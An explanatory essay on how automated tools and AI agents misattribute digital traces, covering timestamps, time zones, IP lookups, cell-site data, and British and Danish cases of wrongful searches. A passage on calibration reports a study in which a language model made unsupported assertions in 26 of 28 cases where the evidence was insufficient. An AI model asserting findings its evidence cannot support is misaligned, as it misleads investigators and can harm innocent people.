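# How automated investigators draw false conclusions from digital traces

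## From a digital record to a claim about a person

Phones, computers, cameras and online services record their own operation. Police forces, employers, banks, journalists and welfare agencies use those records to work out who did something, where and when. Digital forensics is the disciplined form of this work. It has always relied heavily on software, since nobody can read a hard drive by eye, but software now often supplies part of the conclusion too. A program may return a name, a flagged account or a written reconstruction of events, and someone who later reads the output may mistake it for a finding.

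A digital trace is a record that a device, account or service leaves behind, such as a log entry, a photo file or a post. OSAC, an American body that develops standards for forensic science, defines a trace more broadly in *A Framework for Harmonizing Forensic Science Practices and Digital/Multimedia Evidence* (2018), as "any modification, subsequently observable, resulting from an event". The modification can be an absence, such as a gap in a log.

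Metadata is data that describes a file or message (its time, place, device or sender) rather than its content. Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digital Investigation Techniques*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that computers routinely store much more metadata than they show the user. It is also easy to lose, because many platforms re-encode a photo or video on upload, and the metadata on the published copy then describes the new file.

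Provenance means where a trace came from and everything that happened to it before the investigator saw it. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) advises investigators to write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because the original may have disappeared, or people may have shared it by email or in private groups before anyone posted it publicly.

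### Four kinds of automated investigator

An automated investigator is any system that turns digital traces into claims about real people or events. The term covers very different machinery.

Converters reformat raw data so that a person or another program can read it. Conversion doesn't produce an accusation, and users easily forget about it, but a mistake in a converter affects every case that relies on its output.

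Matchers compare one item with many others and rank the candidates, usually by a similarity score. The score is an algorithm's measure of how alike two items are, not the probability that they are the same. OSAC divides identification into selecting candidates and then testing the claim that a given candidate is the right one. A matcher only selects candidates, so anyone who treats its top result as an identification has skipped the test.

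An automated rule flags everyone in a database whose records match a pattern that someone chose in advance as suspicious, including people whose records match for an ordinary reason. For example, a bank's program might freeze every account that sends money to a listed recipient, or a welfare agency's program might mark every claimant whose declared income differs from an employer's figure.

AI agents are language models that plan steps and use tools such as web search on their own. They can run an inquiry from the opening question to the written report. An agent may use converters, matchers and rules along the way and inherit the mistakes of each. Little is known about how often agents add mistakes of their own. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of language models in this kind of work.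 More than twenty named invented output as a concern, but only one measured, from start to finish, how often a system for investigating public sources produced it.

### The chain from record to act

Most accusations that begin with a digital trace climb the same five steps:

1. The record is accurate.
2. The record belongs to this device or account.
3. This person was using the device or account.
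4. The person was at this place at this time.
5. The person did the act.

In this invented case, an AI agent claims more about a person than the records establish. Mara Lind works for a dental practice. The practice's server recorded a successful login to her account at 02:14 on 9 March and an export of the full patient list a minute later. The login came from an internet address assigned to Lind's home broadband connection. An AI agent combines these facts and reports that Lind stole the patient list from home in the middle of the night.

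Every entry in the log is correct, but Lind was on a night train. Months earlier, at the practice's request, she had set up a program on her home computer that logs in every night with her saved password and makes a backup.

| Step | Evidence that would bear on it | The truth in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The record is accurate | A check of the server's clock, and of the log for missing entries | Yes |
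| The account and connection are Lind's | The practice's staff list; the broadband provider's customer records | Yes |
| Lind was using the account | Signs of a person at the home computer, such as keyboard activity | No, a scheduled program logged in |
| Lind was at home at 02:14 | Evidence about Lind herself, such as a witness or a ticket inspection | No |
| Lind stole the list | The practice's instructions to her; where the copy went | No, she had permission for the backup |

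Better evidence for one step does not strengthen the next. An investigator could verify the server's clock to the microsecond and still not know who, if anyone, was sitting at the keyboard. Doubt also accumulates across the steps. If each of the five steps holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59.

Forensic scientists use an older and coarser version of the same ladder, called the hierarchy of propositions. Lyle and colleagues illustrate it with a stolen horse. A source claim is that a ranch hand's boot made the print beside the stall. An activity claim is that he took the horse out, and an offence claim is that he stole it, which a judge or jury has to decide. Each claim is paired with a stated alternative, such as that some other boot left the print. Source claims are the easiest to settle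 and the least consequential because, as the University of Dundee's *Source level propositions* explains, they leave open how and why a trace got where it was found. Digital traces are mostly evidence about source, while accusations are about activity and offence.

The step from account to user is probably the easiest for investigators to skip, because an account usually carries a person's name. OSAC recommends distinguishing the physical person from the email account, user account or credit card under scrutiny. This distinction decided a lawsuit by Cobbler Nevada, a film company that had traced illegal sharing of one of its films to an internet address. According to Techdirt's *Important Appeals Court Ruling*, the company's lawyer soon learned that the address belonged to an adult foster care home, but still pursued the home's operator, Thomas Gonzales. A US federal appeals court upheld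 the dismissal of the case. According to Justia's summary of *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the court reasoned that several people and devices may share one address, so naming the subscriber is only part of identifying who shared the film. The company also argued that Gonzales should have policed his connection even if someone else had shared the film. The ABA Journal reported the judge's response that such a duty would put at risk anyone who shares access with a roommate or lacks the skill to lock out "a frugal neighbor".

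Sometimes a device records a trace when nobody is using it. Horsman, in *Interpreting digital traces*, asks examiners to establish what a trace is and what actions could, or could not, have produced it in its present form. In Horsman's example, a file may be in a folder because a user saved it there or because a program writes its output there by default. Horsman wants examiners to write down the causes they considered, test them on a comparable system and admit that the list may be incomplete. This is slow, and the volume of data encourages quicker methods. The Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Challenges in Modern Digital Investigative Analysis* describes organisations that extract every picture and document from a device without examining whether the user opened a file or knew it was there.

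Personal AI assistants widen this gap. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can send emails, control a web browser and run scheduled tasks for its owner. They argue that the central question in such cases is what the agent did versus what the user "requested, knew, or intended". On the machines they studied, a hidden folder held transcripts of conversations and tool use that can help answer this question. But an investigator who has only the log of a website the assistant used sees activity under the owner's name.

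Even solid proof of what somebody did may not prove that it was wrong. The University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions* gives the example of a kick, which may be lawful or an assault depending on the context. Lind did cause the export, but she had been asked to.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A false positive occurs when a system points to the wrong person, place or event. How many of a system's hits are false depends partly on the system and partly on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases searched.

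The strength of a piece of evidence is a separate quantity, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if a stated alternative is true. Bayes' rule joins the two. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on the claim before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Suppose that one of a firm's 10,000 account holders committed a fraud, and that a matcher compares a trace of the fraud with all of them. It flags the guilty person with probability 0.99 and any given innocent person with probability 0.001. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, which is large, but with no other evidence the prior odds that any one account holder is guilty are only 1 to 9,999. The posterior odds for a flagged person are therefore 990 / 9,999, or roughly 1 to 10. This is a probability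 of guilt of about 9 per cent, because the search should flag about ten innocent people along with the guilty one.

If other evidence shows that only ten people could have committed the fraud, the prior odds become 1 to 9. The same flag from the same matcher then gives posterior odds of 110 to 1, so the probability of guilt is about 99 per cent.

In the search of 10,000 accounts, a flagged person had about a 91 per cent chance of being innocent, although an innocent person had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged. The common mistake is to confuse these two probabilities and conclude that a flagged person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent. Forensic scientists call this transposing the conditional, and Horsman lists avoiding it among the requirements of a logical opinion.

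A likelihood ratio also can't be calculated until someone names the alternative. The 02:14 record is strong evidence for Lind if the alternative is that a stranger with no access to her computer or password logged in, but weak evidence if the alternative is that her backup program did, because her account and home address would appear in the log either way. If the server shows the same login at 02:14 on every earlier night, the ratio drops far below 1 and the evidence favours the program. An automated investigator that didn't consider the backup program would compute the wrong ratio even if its arithmetic were correct.

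The ratios for separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied, provided that each new ratio accounts for what the earlier evidence already covered. Two logs that copy the time from the same faulty clock count as one piece of evidence. A single contrary fact can override a large combined ratio. OSAC gives the example of strong trace evidence against a suspect who has an airtight alibi or was dead at the time. Confidence in the claim is then zero, regardless of the ratio.

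### Whose error?

*The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) borrows the distinction between practitioner error and instrument error from the general literature on forensic error. Practitioner error is a mistake by a person, such as misusing a tool, misreading its result, overstating what the result means, or seeing something that is not there. Instrument error is the difference between the value an instrument indicates and the true value. Training and peer review help against practitioner error, while testing and maintenance help against instrument error.

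Lentz and Sunde studied the faults that a police converter introduced into Danish phone records. They concluded that most of the supposedly technical errors were human ones, because people program the software and somebody had failed to test it. They also suspect that precise-looking numbers make people less careful, because a time given to the second creates an impression of validity that the underlying data may not justify.

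Lyle and colleagues observe that digital processes tend to err systematically, whereas many physical measurements err at random. A converter that misreads one date format will misread it every time, so a second run will give the same wrong date and seem to confirm it. An average error rate is also of little use to someone whose file is in that format. AI agents don't fit this distinction well. An agent both operates the tools and interprets their output, so the instrument does part of the practitioner's work.

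Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. In a well-calibrated system, about eight in ten claims made with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer.

It is hard to get a language model to abstain. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, took 64 cases from the saved logs of AI agents that had carried out simulated banking tasks. The agents had cited their inputs by short labels such as "in-3", and two language models had to work out which earlier record each citation named. When the researchers withheld the table that links labels to records, the only justified answer in 28 of the cases was that the evidence was insufficient. One of the two models, Sonnet, still made an unsupported assertion in 26 of those 28.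 Twenty-two of its assertions matched the complete record, so a test that scored only correctness would have given them full marks. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell the 22 lucky ones from the other four.

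## Timestamps

A timestamp is the part of a record that gives a time, and investigators use it to work out when an event happened and which of two events came first. In the invented case of Mara Lind, the dental practice's log had the right time and the mistakes came later. In many real cases, the time was wrong or somebody misread it, and police went to the homes of uninvolved people.

### How a time gets into a record

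The time an investigator reads depends on the clock, the epoch, the time zone, the rule for when the software writes the field, and the tool that displays it. Suppose Lind's practice is in London and the login happened at 02:14 on 9 March 2026.

The server's clock consists of a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant rate and a circuit that counts the vibrations. Most computers also occasionally fetch the correct time over the network and adjust their clocks to match.

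An epoch is the moment from which a system counts time. Linux counts seconds from midnight on 1 January 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the worldwide reference, which is the same as Greenwich Mean Time (GMT) for this purpose. A Linux server would store the login as 1773022440. Windows counts units of 100 nanoseconds from the start of 1601, and many Apple programs count seconds from the start of 2001.

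A time zone is an offset from UTC, plus the rules for when the offset changes. British clocks match UTC in winter and run an hour ahead of it in summer. Some programs store UTC, some store local time with its offset, and some store local time alone. Local time without an offset causes the most trouble, because the reader has to look elsewhere for the time zone.

A timestamp also depends on when the software writes it. The practice's server could record a login when the request arrives, when it accepts the password or when the session ends. A developer chose one of these, but the column heading may just read "time" and not show which.

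Finally, a tool converts the stored number into a readable date and time. A viewer set to New York time would show Lind's login at 22:14 on 8 March. That is correct, but if someone copies it into a report without the words "New York", the login will appear to have happened the previous evening.

### Where it goes wrong

Clocks are less accurate than people tend to assume. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion-detection software handles time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, only about 74 per cent of which had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. A clock can be off by a fixed amount, or it can drift. A clock whose crystal runs slow by 20 parts per million loses about 1.7 seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year if uncorrected.

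If a computer's clock is wrong by a fixed amount, its timestamps still put the events on that computer in the right order, but comparing them with another computer's timestamps can reverse the order. According to Heinzl and Nissl, two timestamps establish which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' maximum errors. If each clock may be off by up to ten seconds, a login recorded at 14:00:05 on one computer and a deletion recorded at 14:00:20 on another could have happened in either order. Examiners can narrow the possible error with time anchors, which are events whose time they know independently.

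A mistaken epoch is usually easy to notice because it produces an implausible date. Lind's login, for example, would fall on 9 March 2057 if it were read as a count from 2001. An error of one hour is harder to notice because the resulting time is still plausible.

A program that reads UTC timestamps as British local time gets them right in winter but puts every event an hour off in summer. It can pass all its tests in January and start producing wrong answers at the end of March.

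Clock changes also complicate local timestamps. On 25 October 2026 British clocks went back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 happened twice. If a log records local time without a UTC offset, it might hold one entry from 01:50 before the change and another from 01:10 after it. The second event came twenty minutes after the first, but sorting the log by time puts it forty minutes before. On 29 March 2026 the clocks went forward from 01:00 to 02:00, so there was no 01:30 in Britain that day.

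Copying can reset a date. When a user copies a file on Windows, the copy normally gets a new creation date and keeps the old modification date, so the file appears to have changed before it existed. An investigator who takes the creation date for the date of writing will put the author at the keyboard on the day of the copying. (People also alter dates on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

Some timestamp fields have misleading names. The Unix field "ctime" holds the time of the last change to a file or to its metadata, such as its permissions, though the name is easily read as "creation time". A "last accessed" date may show when a virus scanner read the file rather than when a person opened it, and many systems update it only occasionally to save work.

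Heinzl and Nissl distinguish event time, when something happened according to the device that sensed it, from observation time, when the record reached whoever collects it. The *Half-yearly report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2015) describes how British police confused two such times while looking for a child in crisis. The report came from IOCCO, the office that then inspected how British authorities obtained phone and internet records. The child had contacted an organisation online, and its referral form gave both the time of the contact and the time staff captured the child's internet address. An officer used the capture time. By then a different household had the address, so police visited a home where no children lived. They later found the child safe. In another case, an organisation read out both times over the phone without explaining which was which, and police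 again went to the wrong place.

### One hour off, and the wrong household

These mix-ups are possible because many internet providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016 explains that these providers have more customers than addresses and assign addresses only to customers who are online. When one customer logs off, the next gets the address. An investigator who wants the name of the customer behind an address therefore has to give the provider a time as well.

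In this invented example, somebody uploads an illegal image to a website on 14 July 2026. The website's log gives the uploader's address as 203.0.113.45 and the time as 21:40:12 UTC. British Summer Time (BST) is an hour ahead of UTC, so the upload happened at 22:40:12 by a British clock. The internet provider keeps its customer records in BST:

| Customer | Held the address from | Until |
|---|---|---|
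| Household A | 17:30:05 | 22:04:51 |
| Household B | 22:11:20 | 06:48:02 the next day |

Household B had the address at 22:40:12 BST. But the officer who fills in the request copies 21:40:12 from the log and overlooks the time zone. The provider looks up 21:40:12 BST and returns Household A's name, so police search A's home.

Every record is accurate, and a second request with the same time would return the same name. The period for which the customer held the address, often called the lease, would help. Household A gave up the address less than 25 minutes after the time on the request, so a one-hour error is enough to change the answer. If A had held the address for the whole week, the error would not have mattered. A lease saved a piece of evidence in a drug-smuggling case that IOCCO describes. Officers had requested six lookups in GMT instead of BST, and nobody could repeat the lookups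 because the providers had since deleted the data. However, the one result that prosecutors meant to use included the lease, which showed that the customer had kept the same address for several months.

If customers hold an address for L hours at a time and the event falls at a random point in that period, a timestamp error of h hours (with h smaller than L) leads to the wrong customer with probability h/L. In this simple model, a one-hour error has about a 4 per cent chance of leading to the wrong customer with 24-hour leases and a 50 per cent chance with two-hour leases.

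IOCCO gives figures for two of its cases. In 2016 one authority sent 85 requests with times an hour out, and two of them (2.4 per cent) returned people unconnected with any investigation. In an earlier case an officer submitted 104 addresses with times five hours out. Investigators managed to repeat 101 of the lookups, and ten (9.9 per cent) returned a different name and premises. Both rates would fit customers who keep an address for about two days, but with so few cases the agreement may be luck.

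Most mistakes of this kind therefore do no damage, which makes them harder to notice. In the case of the 104 addresses, police carried out ten searches before anyone spotted the error, and all ten turned up incriminating material.

The arrest of an innocent person in 2018 followed almost the same course as the invented case. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which succeeded IOCCO, reports that the police application was accurate, but staff entered the wrong time zone when sending the request to the provider. The address had passed to another customer during the hour in question, so police arrested someone who had no connection to the images they were investigating.

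### Searches and arrests in Britain

In Britain an officer writes the application, and a specialist called the single point of contact sends it to the provider. Any of the three can get the time wrong.

A fraud case from 2014 shows how many small steps a time conversion involves. The raw log entry, in Pacific Standard Time, was "2/7/2014 3:13:46 PM". The officer had to swap the American month and day to get 7 February, convert the time to 15:13:46, and add eight hours to reach 23:13:46 GMT. The officer got the date right but missed the "PM", wrote 03:13:46, added eight hours and asked who had used the IP address at 11:13:46. This led police to a house in an adjoining county, but they already had a named suspect and soon saw that the occupant had no connection with him.

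In 2016 a police force trying to trace a stolen Xbox read a login time in Pacific Standard Time as GMT and visited the wrong home. The IOCCO inspectors' account gives the difference as seven hours, but GMT is eight hours ahead of Pacific Standard Time and seven ahead of Pacific Daylight Time, so the account has either the time zone or the figure wrong.

A fault in a provider's software did more damage than either officer. Early in 2013 the provider began storing all its records in GMT, but nobody told the staff who ran the system that answered police requests. The system still prompted police for the prevailing British time. In summer, police entered the correct time in BST, the system treated it as GMT, and the reply named whoever had held the address an hour later. The fault emerged in May 2014, when a specialist urgently looking for a vulnerable person phoned the provider as well as using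 the system. Staff there checked by hand and gave a different name from the one the system had returned.

The provider then identified 98 replies that the fault might have affected, and 94 of them changed on a second run. This is a far higher share than in the cases above, perhaps because the provider had already set aside requests that the fault could not have affected. In 31 of the 94, the system had originally returned no customer. In three others, police investigating child abuse had searched the homes of unconnected people and arrested one person. Forensic examiners found nothing incriminating on any of the computers. IOCCO commented that the lack of evidence should have led the forces to question the data after the first search, in September 2013, which would have prevented the other two.

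IOCCO counted five searches of unconnected premises among the serious errors of 2014. A missing underscore in an email address led to one of them. Time conversion errors led to the other four, including the only one that involved an arrest. Three of these resulted from this provider's fault, and the fourth from another company's system, whose times were seven hours off.

Inspectors publish figures every year, but mostly for all causes together, including mistyped phone numbers and addresses. The Independent covered the results for 2017. *Report published on use of covert powers* (Jacques, 2022) covered those for 2020, when all four harmful cases depended on identifying which customer held an address at a given time. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* mentions a wrongful arrest without giving its cause.

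| Year | Cases investigated | Judged serious or harmful | Outcomes, from all causes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24 | 17 | Five searches of unconnected premises, one with an arrest | IOCCO |
| 2016 | 35 | 29 | Seven cases of wrongful search or arrest, nine of mistaken visits | IOCCO |
| 2017 | 33 | 24 | Police interviewed or arrested 19 innocent people in 11 cases | The Independent |
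| 2018 | 24 | 22 | IPCO told eight people of their right to go to a tribunal | IPCO |
| 2020 | 29 | 4 | Three cases concerned uploads of indecent images | Jacques |
| 2023 | 11 | 2 | One wrongful arrest; one case about the seizure of migrants' phones | IPCO |
| 2024 | 9 | 0 | Several mistaken visits | IPCO |

Wrong dates and times were behind at least three of the seven wrongful searches and arrests in 2016. In one of them, somebody typed the wrong day and month into a request. Police searched a family's home, seized a large number of devices and interviewed all four occupants, and social services separated two children from their parents for a weekend. The mistake came to light after the family's solicitor obtained the lookup results and the account holder questioned them. In 2018, according to IPCO, confusion over the time zone used by a new public Wi-Fi service led police to search an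 innocent family's home. A review of similar requests found a second case, in which officers had seized devices. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes a case in which a specialist selected 2019 instead of 2018 on the request form, and police arrested the customer who had the address a year later.

Part of the fall shown in the table is due to a change in definition. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 counts an error as "serious" only if it causes significant prejudice or harm, and only public authorities' errors now qualify, not providers'. Time zones caused an error again in 2024, when a member of police staff chose the wrong one while trying to locate someone who had contacted a helpline, and officers went to the wrong address. IPCO judged that the mistake had done no significant harm.

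Total reported errors rose from 903 in 2018 to 1,730 in 2024, which was about 0.5 per cent of that year's authorisations. A wrong date or time accounted for 27 per cent of errors in 2014, 38 per cent in 2016 and 27 per cent in 2024. The 2015 share was about 38 per cent, going by the chart in IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016). These shares also include requests for the wrong span of dates, so they overstate how common conversion mistakes are. The specialists, who do this work every day, made 349 of the 470 date and time errors in 2024.

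There has probably been some real improvement too. IPCO called incorrect time conversion "a persistent issue" in its report on 2018 and noted that specialists had relied on online converters with various flaws. The Home Office released a purpose-built tool in February 2019, and police now check each other's lookups.

Wrong lookups have most often been exposed by a fact that didn't fit, such as an existing suspect, a house without children or an elderly woman at the door. Child abuse investigations often lack such facts because the internet address is the only lead. IOCCO adds that when children live in the identified home, officers are reluctant to wait for checks that might expose an error.

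### What software does with time

Intrusion-detection programs order timestamps automatically and on a much larger scale, reading the activity logs of many computers to try to piece together an attack. Heinzl and Nissl searched the literature in October 2026 and found that the developers of current systems state no limit on how wrong the clocks may be. In 28 of the 38 papers whose assumptions they checked, the developers either trusted the logs or declared tampering out of scope. None specified which conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged.

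Heinzl and Nissl examine an attack in which someone reads a password on computer A, and the same password later opens a session on computer B. The theft could have led to the session only if the reading came first. If the two clocks may differ by up to δ, the logs are enough to show this only when the time on B is more than δ after the time on A. A program that sorts the records by time will give an order even when the gap is too small to show which came first. A missing login record also does not show that there was no login, although a program may treat it that way. The length of time a program analyses at once matters too. One system in the review, CrossGuard, analysed activity in 15-minute windows, but the steps of the attack in its industrial test were 45 to 75 minutes apart, so no window could contain two of them.

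Language models have also had trouble putting events in order. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested models on shuffled lists of historical events, using only events that the model could already date correctly. GPT-4.1 sorted every pair correctly, but only 45 per cent of lists of five, 10 per cent of lists of ten and none of the lists of twenty. Its lists of twenty still correlated at 0.96 with the true order, but even a small error can matter in an investigation, where the swapped pair may be a threat and the reply to it. GPT-5, when set to reason at medium or high effort, made no ordering mistakes at any length, so newer models may no longer have this weakness. However, historical events are easier to order than device logs, because their dates all come from one calendar and don't depend on clocks that may be wrong.

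*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) presents CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark that tests time conversion. It covers clock changes, offsets that are not whole hours (Kathmandu is 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC), the international date line, week numbers and working days. A program generated 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions. GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 in a more natural style, and three people checked those. An answer scores only if it matches the correct one exactly. If a question involves a time that never existed, such as one in the hour skipped in spring, the correct answer can be to abstain.

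The open models that gave usable results scored between 10.2 and 28.0 per cent on the 500 natural questions, with no examples or special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8 per cent and GPT-5-nano 73.2. Training on the generated questions raised four open models to between 74.6 and 86.6 per cent on new questions from the same generator, but the three with valid results on the natural questions scored only 36.6 to 45.2 per cent on those. They seem to have mostly learned the generator's phrasing.

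Part of that drop comes from the scoring. The 25 natural questions on week numbers call for a date, but the training questions had taught the models to give a week label. The best of the three, Mistral-7B, also left 68 of the 500 questions unanswered, which the researchers counted as wrong. It answered about 52 per cent of the rest correctly. All the models are small by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform.

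The finding about answer format is likely to hold for longer. When the researchers spelled out the required format to Phi-4, an open model, valid formatting rose from 74.6 to 97.8 per cent of its answers to the generated questions, but correct answers fell from 40.8 to 35.8 per cent. A well-formatted timestamp with an explicit offset is therefore not evidence that the conversion was right.

An AI agent doesn't need to do this arithmetic itself. It can call an ordinary time-zone library, as the benchmark's generator did. But the agent has to give the library the record's time zone, which the benchmark supplies with each question. The officer who submitted 104 addresses with times that were five hours off also had a document that gave the right zone, but still requested the data in GMT.

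## Locating a phone or a computer

Most evidence about where a person was is evidence about where their phone or computer was, and its precision varies enormously. A phone company's records may narrow a phone's position to a few square kilometres. A phone's own estimate is often accurate to about 20 metres, while an internet address may reveal only a country. Mapping software will mark all of these locations with the same pin, regardless of their precision.

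### Which antenna a phone uses

A cell-site record is a phone company's record of which mast and antenna handled a call, message or data session. In the Danish records that Lentz and Sunde studied, each activity has its own row, with details such as the time, the duration and the first and last mast used. The companies keep these records to bill customers and run their networks. Investigators infer the phone's location from the equipment that served it.

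A mast usually serves three areas, called cells, each covering about a third of the circle around it. A switched-on phone keeps measuring the signals of the cells within reach. While idle, it selects one with a good signal and normally switches only when another is better by some margin. Once a call or data session starts, the network chooses the cell based on the phone's measurements and how busy each cell is, and it may move the phone to another cell during a call.

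Suppose one antenna on a suburban mast faces north and reaches 3 kilometres. Its cell is a 120-degree slice of a circle centred on the mast, with an area of about 9.4 square kilometres (a third of π × 3²). At 3,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 28,000 people live there. A phone beside the mast and a phone 3 kilometres north of it would produce the same record.

Real cells have irregular edges. Lentz and Sunde list mast height, antenna frequency and power, vegetation, buildings and terrain among the things that shape a cell. Signals also carry further over water than over land. A cell may therefore have a gap behind a hill and extend far across a bay. In towns, most places lie within reach of several cells.

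Some networks also log how long a signal takes to travel between the phone and the mast, which gives a rough distance. In 4G networks, the basic timing step corresponds to about 78 metres. Even in ideal conditions, a reading of 2 kilometres would place the phone only somewhere within a curved strip 78 metres wide and more than 4 kilometres long.

A phone can connect to a mast that isn't the nearest one. Suppose a phone is 1 kilometre from mast A and 2.2 kilometres from mast B, and both masts transmit with equal power. Engineers measure signal strength in decibels, and a drop of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power. By a typical rule of thumb for built-up areas, the extra distance weakens B's signal by 35 × log₁₀(2.2), or about 12 decibels. But if a block of flats weakens A's signal by 20 decibels, B's signal is 8 decibels stronger and the phone will probably use B. A crowd can also cause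 a phone to use a more distant mast, because a cell that has reached its capacity may pass a call to the next mast.

Two calls made a few minutes apart from the same sofa can go through different masts. Software that joins the masts with a line will then show a journey that nobody made. The records support the claim that the phone was within the area each antenna could serve at the time of each call, but not that it was at a particular address in that area.

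### The Danish phone-data errors

In November 2010 a Danish police unit called the Telecenter began converting the phone companies' records into a single format before sending them to detectives. Lentz and Sunde cite a review by the consultancy Deloitte, which counted 100 different formats in the incoming data between 2011 and 2019, including 30 ways of writing a date. The Telecenter had assigned one person to keep the software up to date with these formats.

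The converter sometimes lost rows. To get data to detectives quickly, the Telecenter had added a timer that sent each file after a set period, such as an hour, whether or not the software had finished converting it, so detectives sometimes received only part of the data. *Afrapportering* (2021), by Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, the independent group that oversaw the later review of criminal cases, describes a second cause. After a software update changed how the system loaded converted data, the system began to skip whole sections of files.

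If a defendant says he phoned a friend from across town, but the row for that call is missing from the converted file, he loses evidence for his alibi and also looks like a liar. Detectives were unlikely to notice missing rows, because before 2018 they did not routinely compare the converted files with the originals. Some did report discrepancies, but the Telecenter long blamed temporary technical trouble or user mistakes. It corrected the fault in March 2019. In June the authorities told defence lawyers that 10,776 cases needed checking.

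An automated comparison found errors in 1,939 of about 38,000 data requests, or 5 per cent. The share of affected cases can be much higher, since one case may involve many requests. Police districts checked 489 of the convictions that reviewers later examined and found that rows of data had been lost in 96, about 20 per cent.

Other calls were missing before the data reached the police. In one investigation, officers tapping a phone recorded a call that did not appear in the phone company's records. The company had left calls over 4G and Wi-Fi out of the data it supplied. In July 2019 the Director of Public Prosecutions told prosecutors to be very cautious about treating a missing record as a sign that no call was made. At another company, a fault in the records of some forwarded calls made it look as if a phone had called itself.

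Some mast positions were also wrong. For a short time in 2016 the Telecenter's software converted some coordinates twice, which moved masts by about 222 metres on the map, and another fault moved them by about 100 metres. The phone companies also supplied wrong positions. They had moved some masts without updating the register, and swapped coordinates put others far outside Denmark, according to Lentz and Sunde. The newspaper *Politiken* compared the masts' registered addresses with their coordinates and found that one mast's were more than 100 kilometres apart.

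An error of 100 kilometres should be obvious on a map, but one of 222 metres is easy to miss, and how much it matters depends on the size of the cell. The table shows the effect of shifting the 120-degree slice described above by 222 metres in the direction the antenna faces.

| Reach of the antenna | Area of the cell | Share of the mapped area that falls outside the true cell |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.09 km² | 91% |
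| 1 km | 1.0 km² | 34% |
| 3 km | 9.4 km² | 12% |
| 10 km | 105 km² | 4% |

The error hardly matters in the countryside, where cells are large, but in a city centre it could put almost the whole cell on the wrong streets.

A mast's postal address can also be misleading. The oversight group found a rural mast whose address covered seven plots of land, and the mast was 730 metres closer to the crime scene than the address indicated. Danish police guidelines now require officers to use a mast's coordinates, after checking where it physically stands. In its own checks, the group usually started from the address because it worried about errors in the coordinates.

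### Thirty-two releases and no reopened convictions

On 18 August 2019 Denmark's Director of Public Prosecutions barred prosecutors for two months from using phone data in trials and detention hearings. In September an AFP report, *Danish justice system rocked by flawed phone location evidence* (Saudi Gazette, 2019), said that 32 people, "either serving sentences or in pre-trial detention", had been released. A reader could easily conclude that faulty data had put 32 innocent people in jail.

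The justice ministry gave parliament a more ordinary explanation for the releases in its *endeligt svar på spørgsmål 185* (Justitsministeriet, 2019). Prosecutors had to check whether they could justify holding each remand prisoner without the phone data. They released a suspect only if they didn't have enough other evidence and couldn't get it straight away. A release therefore didn't mean anyone had found an error in that suspect's data. The instruction applied to people under arrest or awaiting trial, so it doesn't explain why AFP mentioned people serving sentences.

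By February 2020 reviewers had checked 213 convictions and thought that phone data might have influenced the outcome in 38. They found no relevant errors in those 38 and reopened none. The full review ended in December 2020. According to *Opsamling på tematilsyn om teledata* (2021), a summary by the Director of Public Prosecutions (Rigsadvokaten), reviewers examined about 5,000 cases in which the defendant had denied guilt and gone to prison, and found no grounds to reopen or appeal any of them. The oversight group checked about 120 of these itself and agreed. Police had also re-examined 840 unsolved cases of serious violent crime, and the corrected data did not lead to a charge in any of them.

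Thirteen convicted people asked a special court to reopen their cases. By late April 2021, the court had refused 11 requests and shelved one, and one was pending. In the shelved case, the reviewers had found errors that could have affected the verdict but concluded that the errors did not meet the legal test for reopening.

The result was reassuring partly because the lost rows mostly concerned phones or times irrelevant to the charge. The oversight group also found that phone data was never the only evidence of a suspect's movements in the cases it examined. However, police and prosecutors did most of the review themselves, and in 24 cases they could find neither the original nor the converted data. They also left out people who had confessed, unless the person or their lawyer asked for a check. This could be a serious gap, because someone may plead guilty after hearing that phone records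 prove where they were.

### A guilty plea in Oregon

In May 2002 a dog walker found the body of Jerri Williams in Kelley Point Park in Portland, Oregon. Williams's girlfriend, Lisa Roberts, denied killing her. According to Willamette Week's *Magical Mystery Tower*, the prosecutor told Roberts's lawyer only days before her 2004 trial that phone mast data could pinpoint her phone at 10:28 on the morning of the murder. Police believed she had left the body in the park shortly before then. On her lawyer's advice, Roberts pleaded guilty to manslaughter and accepted a 15-year sentence.

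The mast was three miles from the park. An antenna that reached the park and covered a third of a circle would have served at least nine square miles. A technician at the phone company Verizon said he could work out her position more precisely from the strength of her phone's signal, but he would not explain how, because the method involved proprietary code. A single reading of signal strength can't give a position, since a nearby phone behind a thick wall and a distant phone in the open may produce the same reading.

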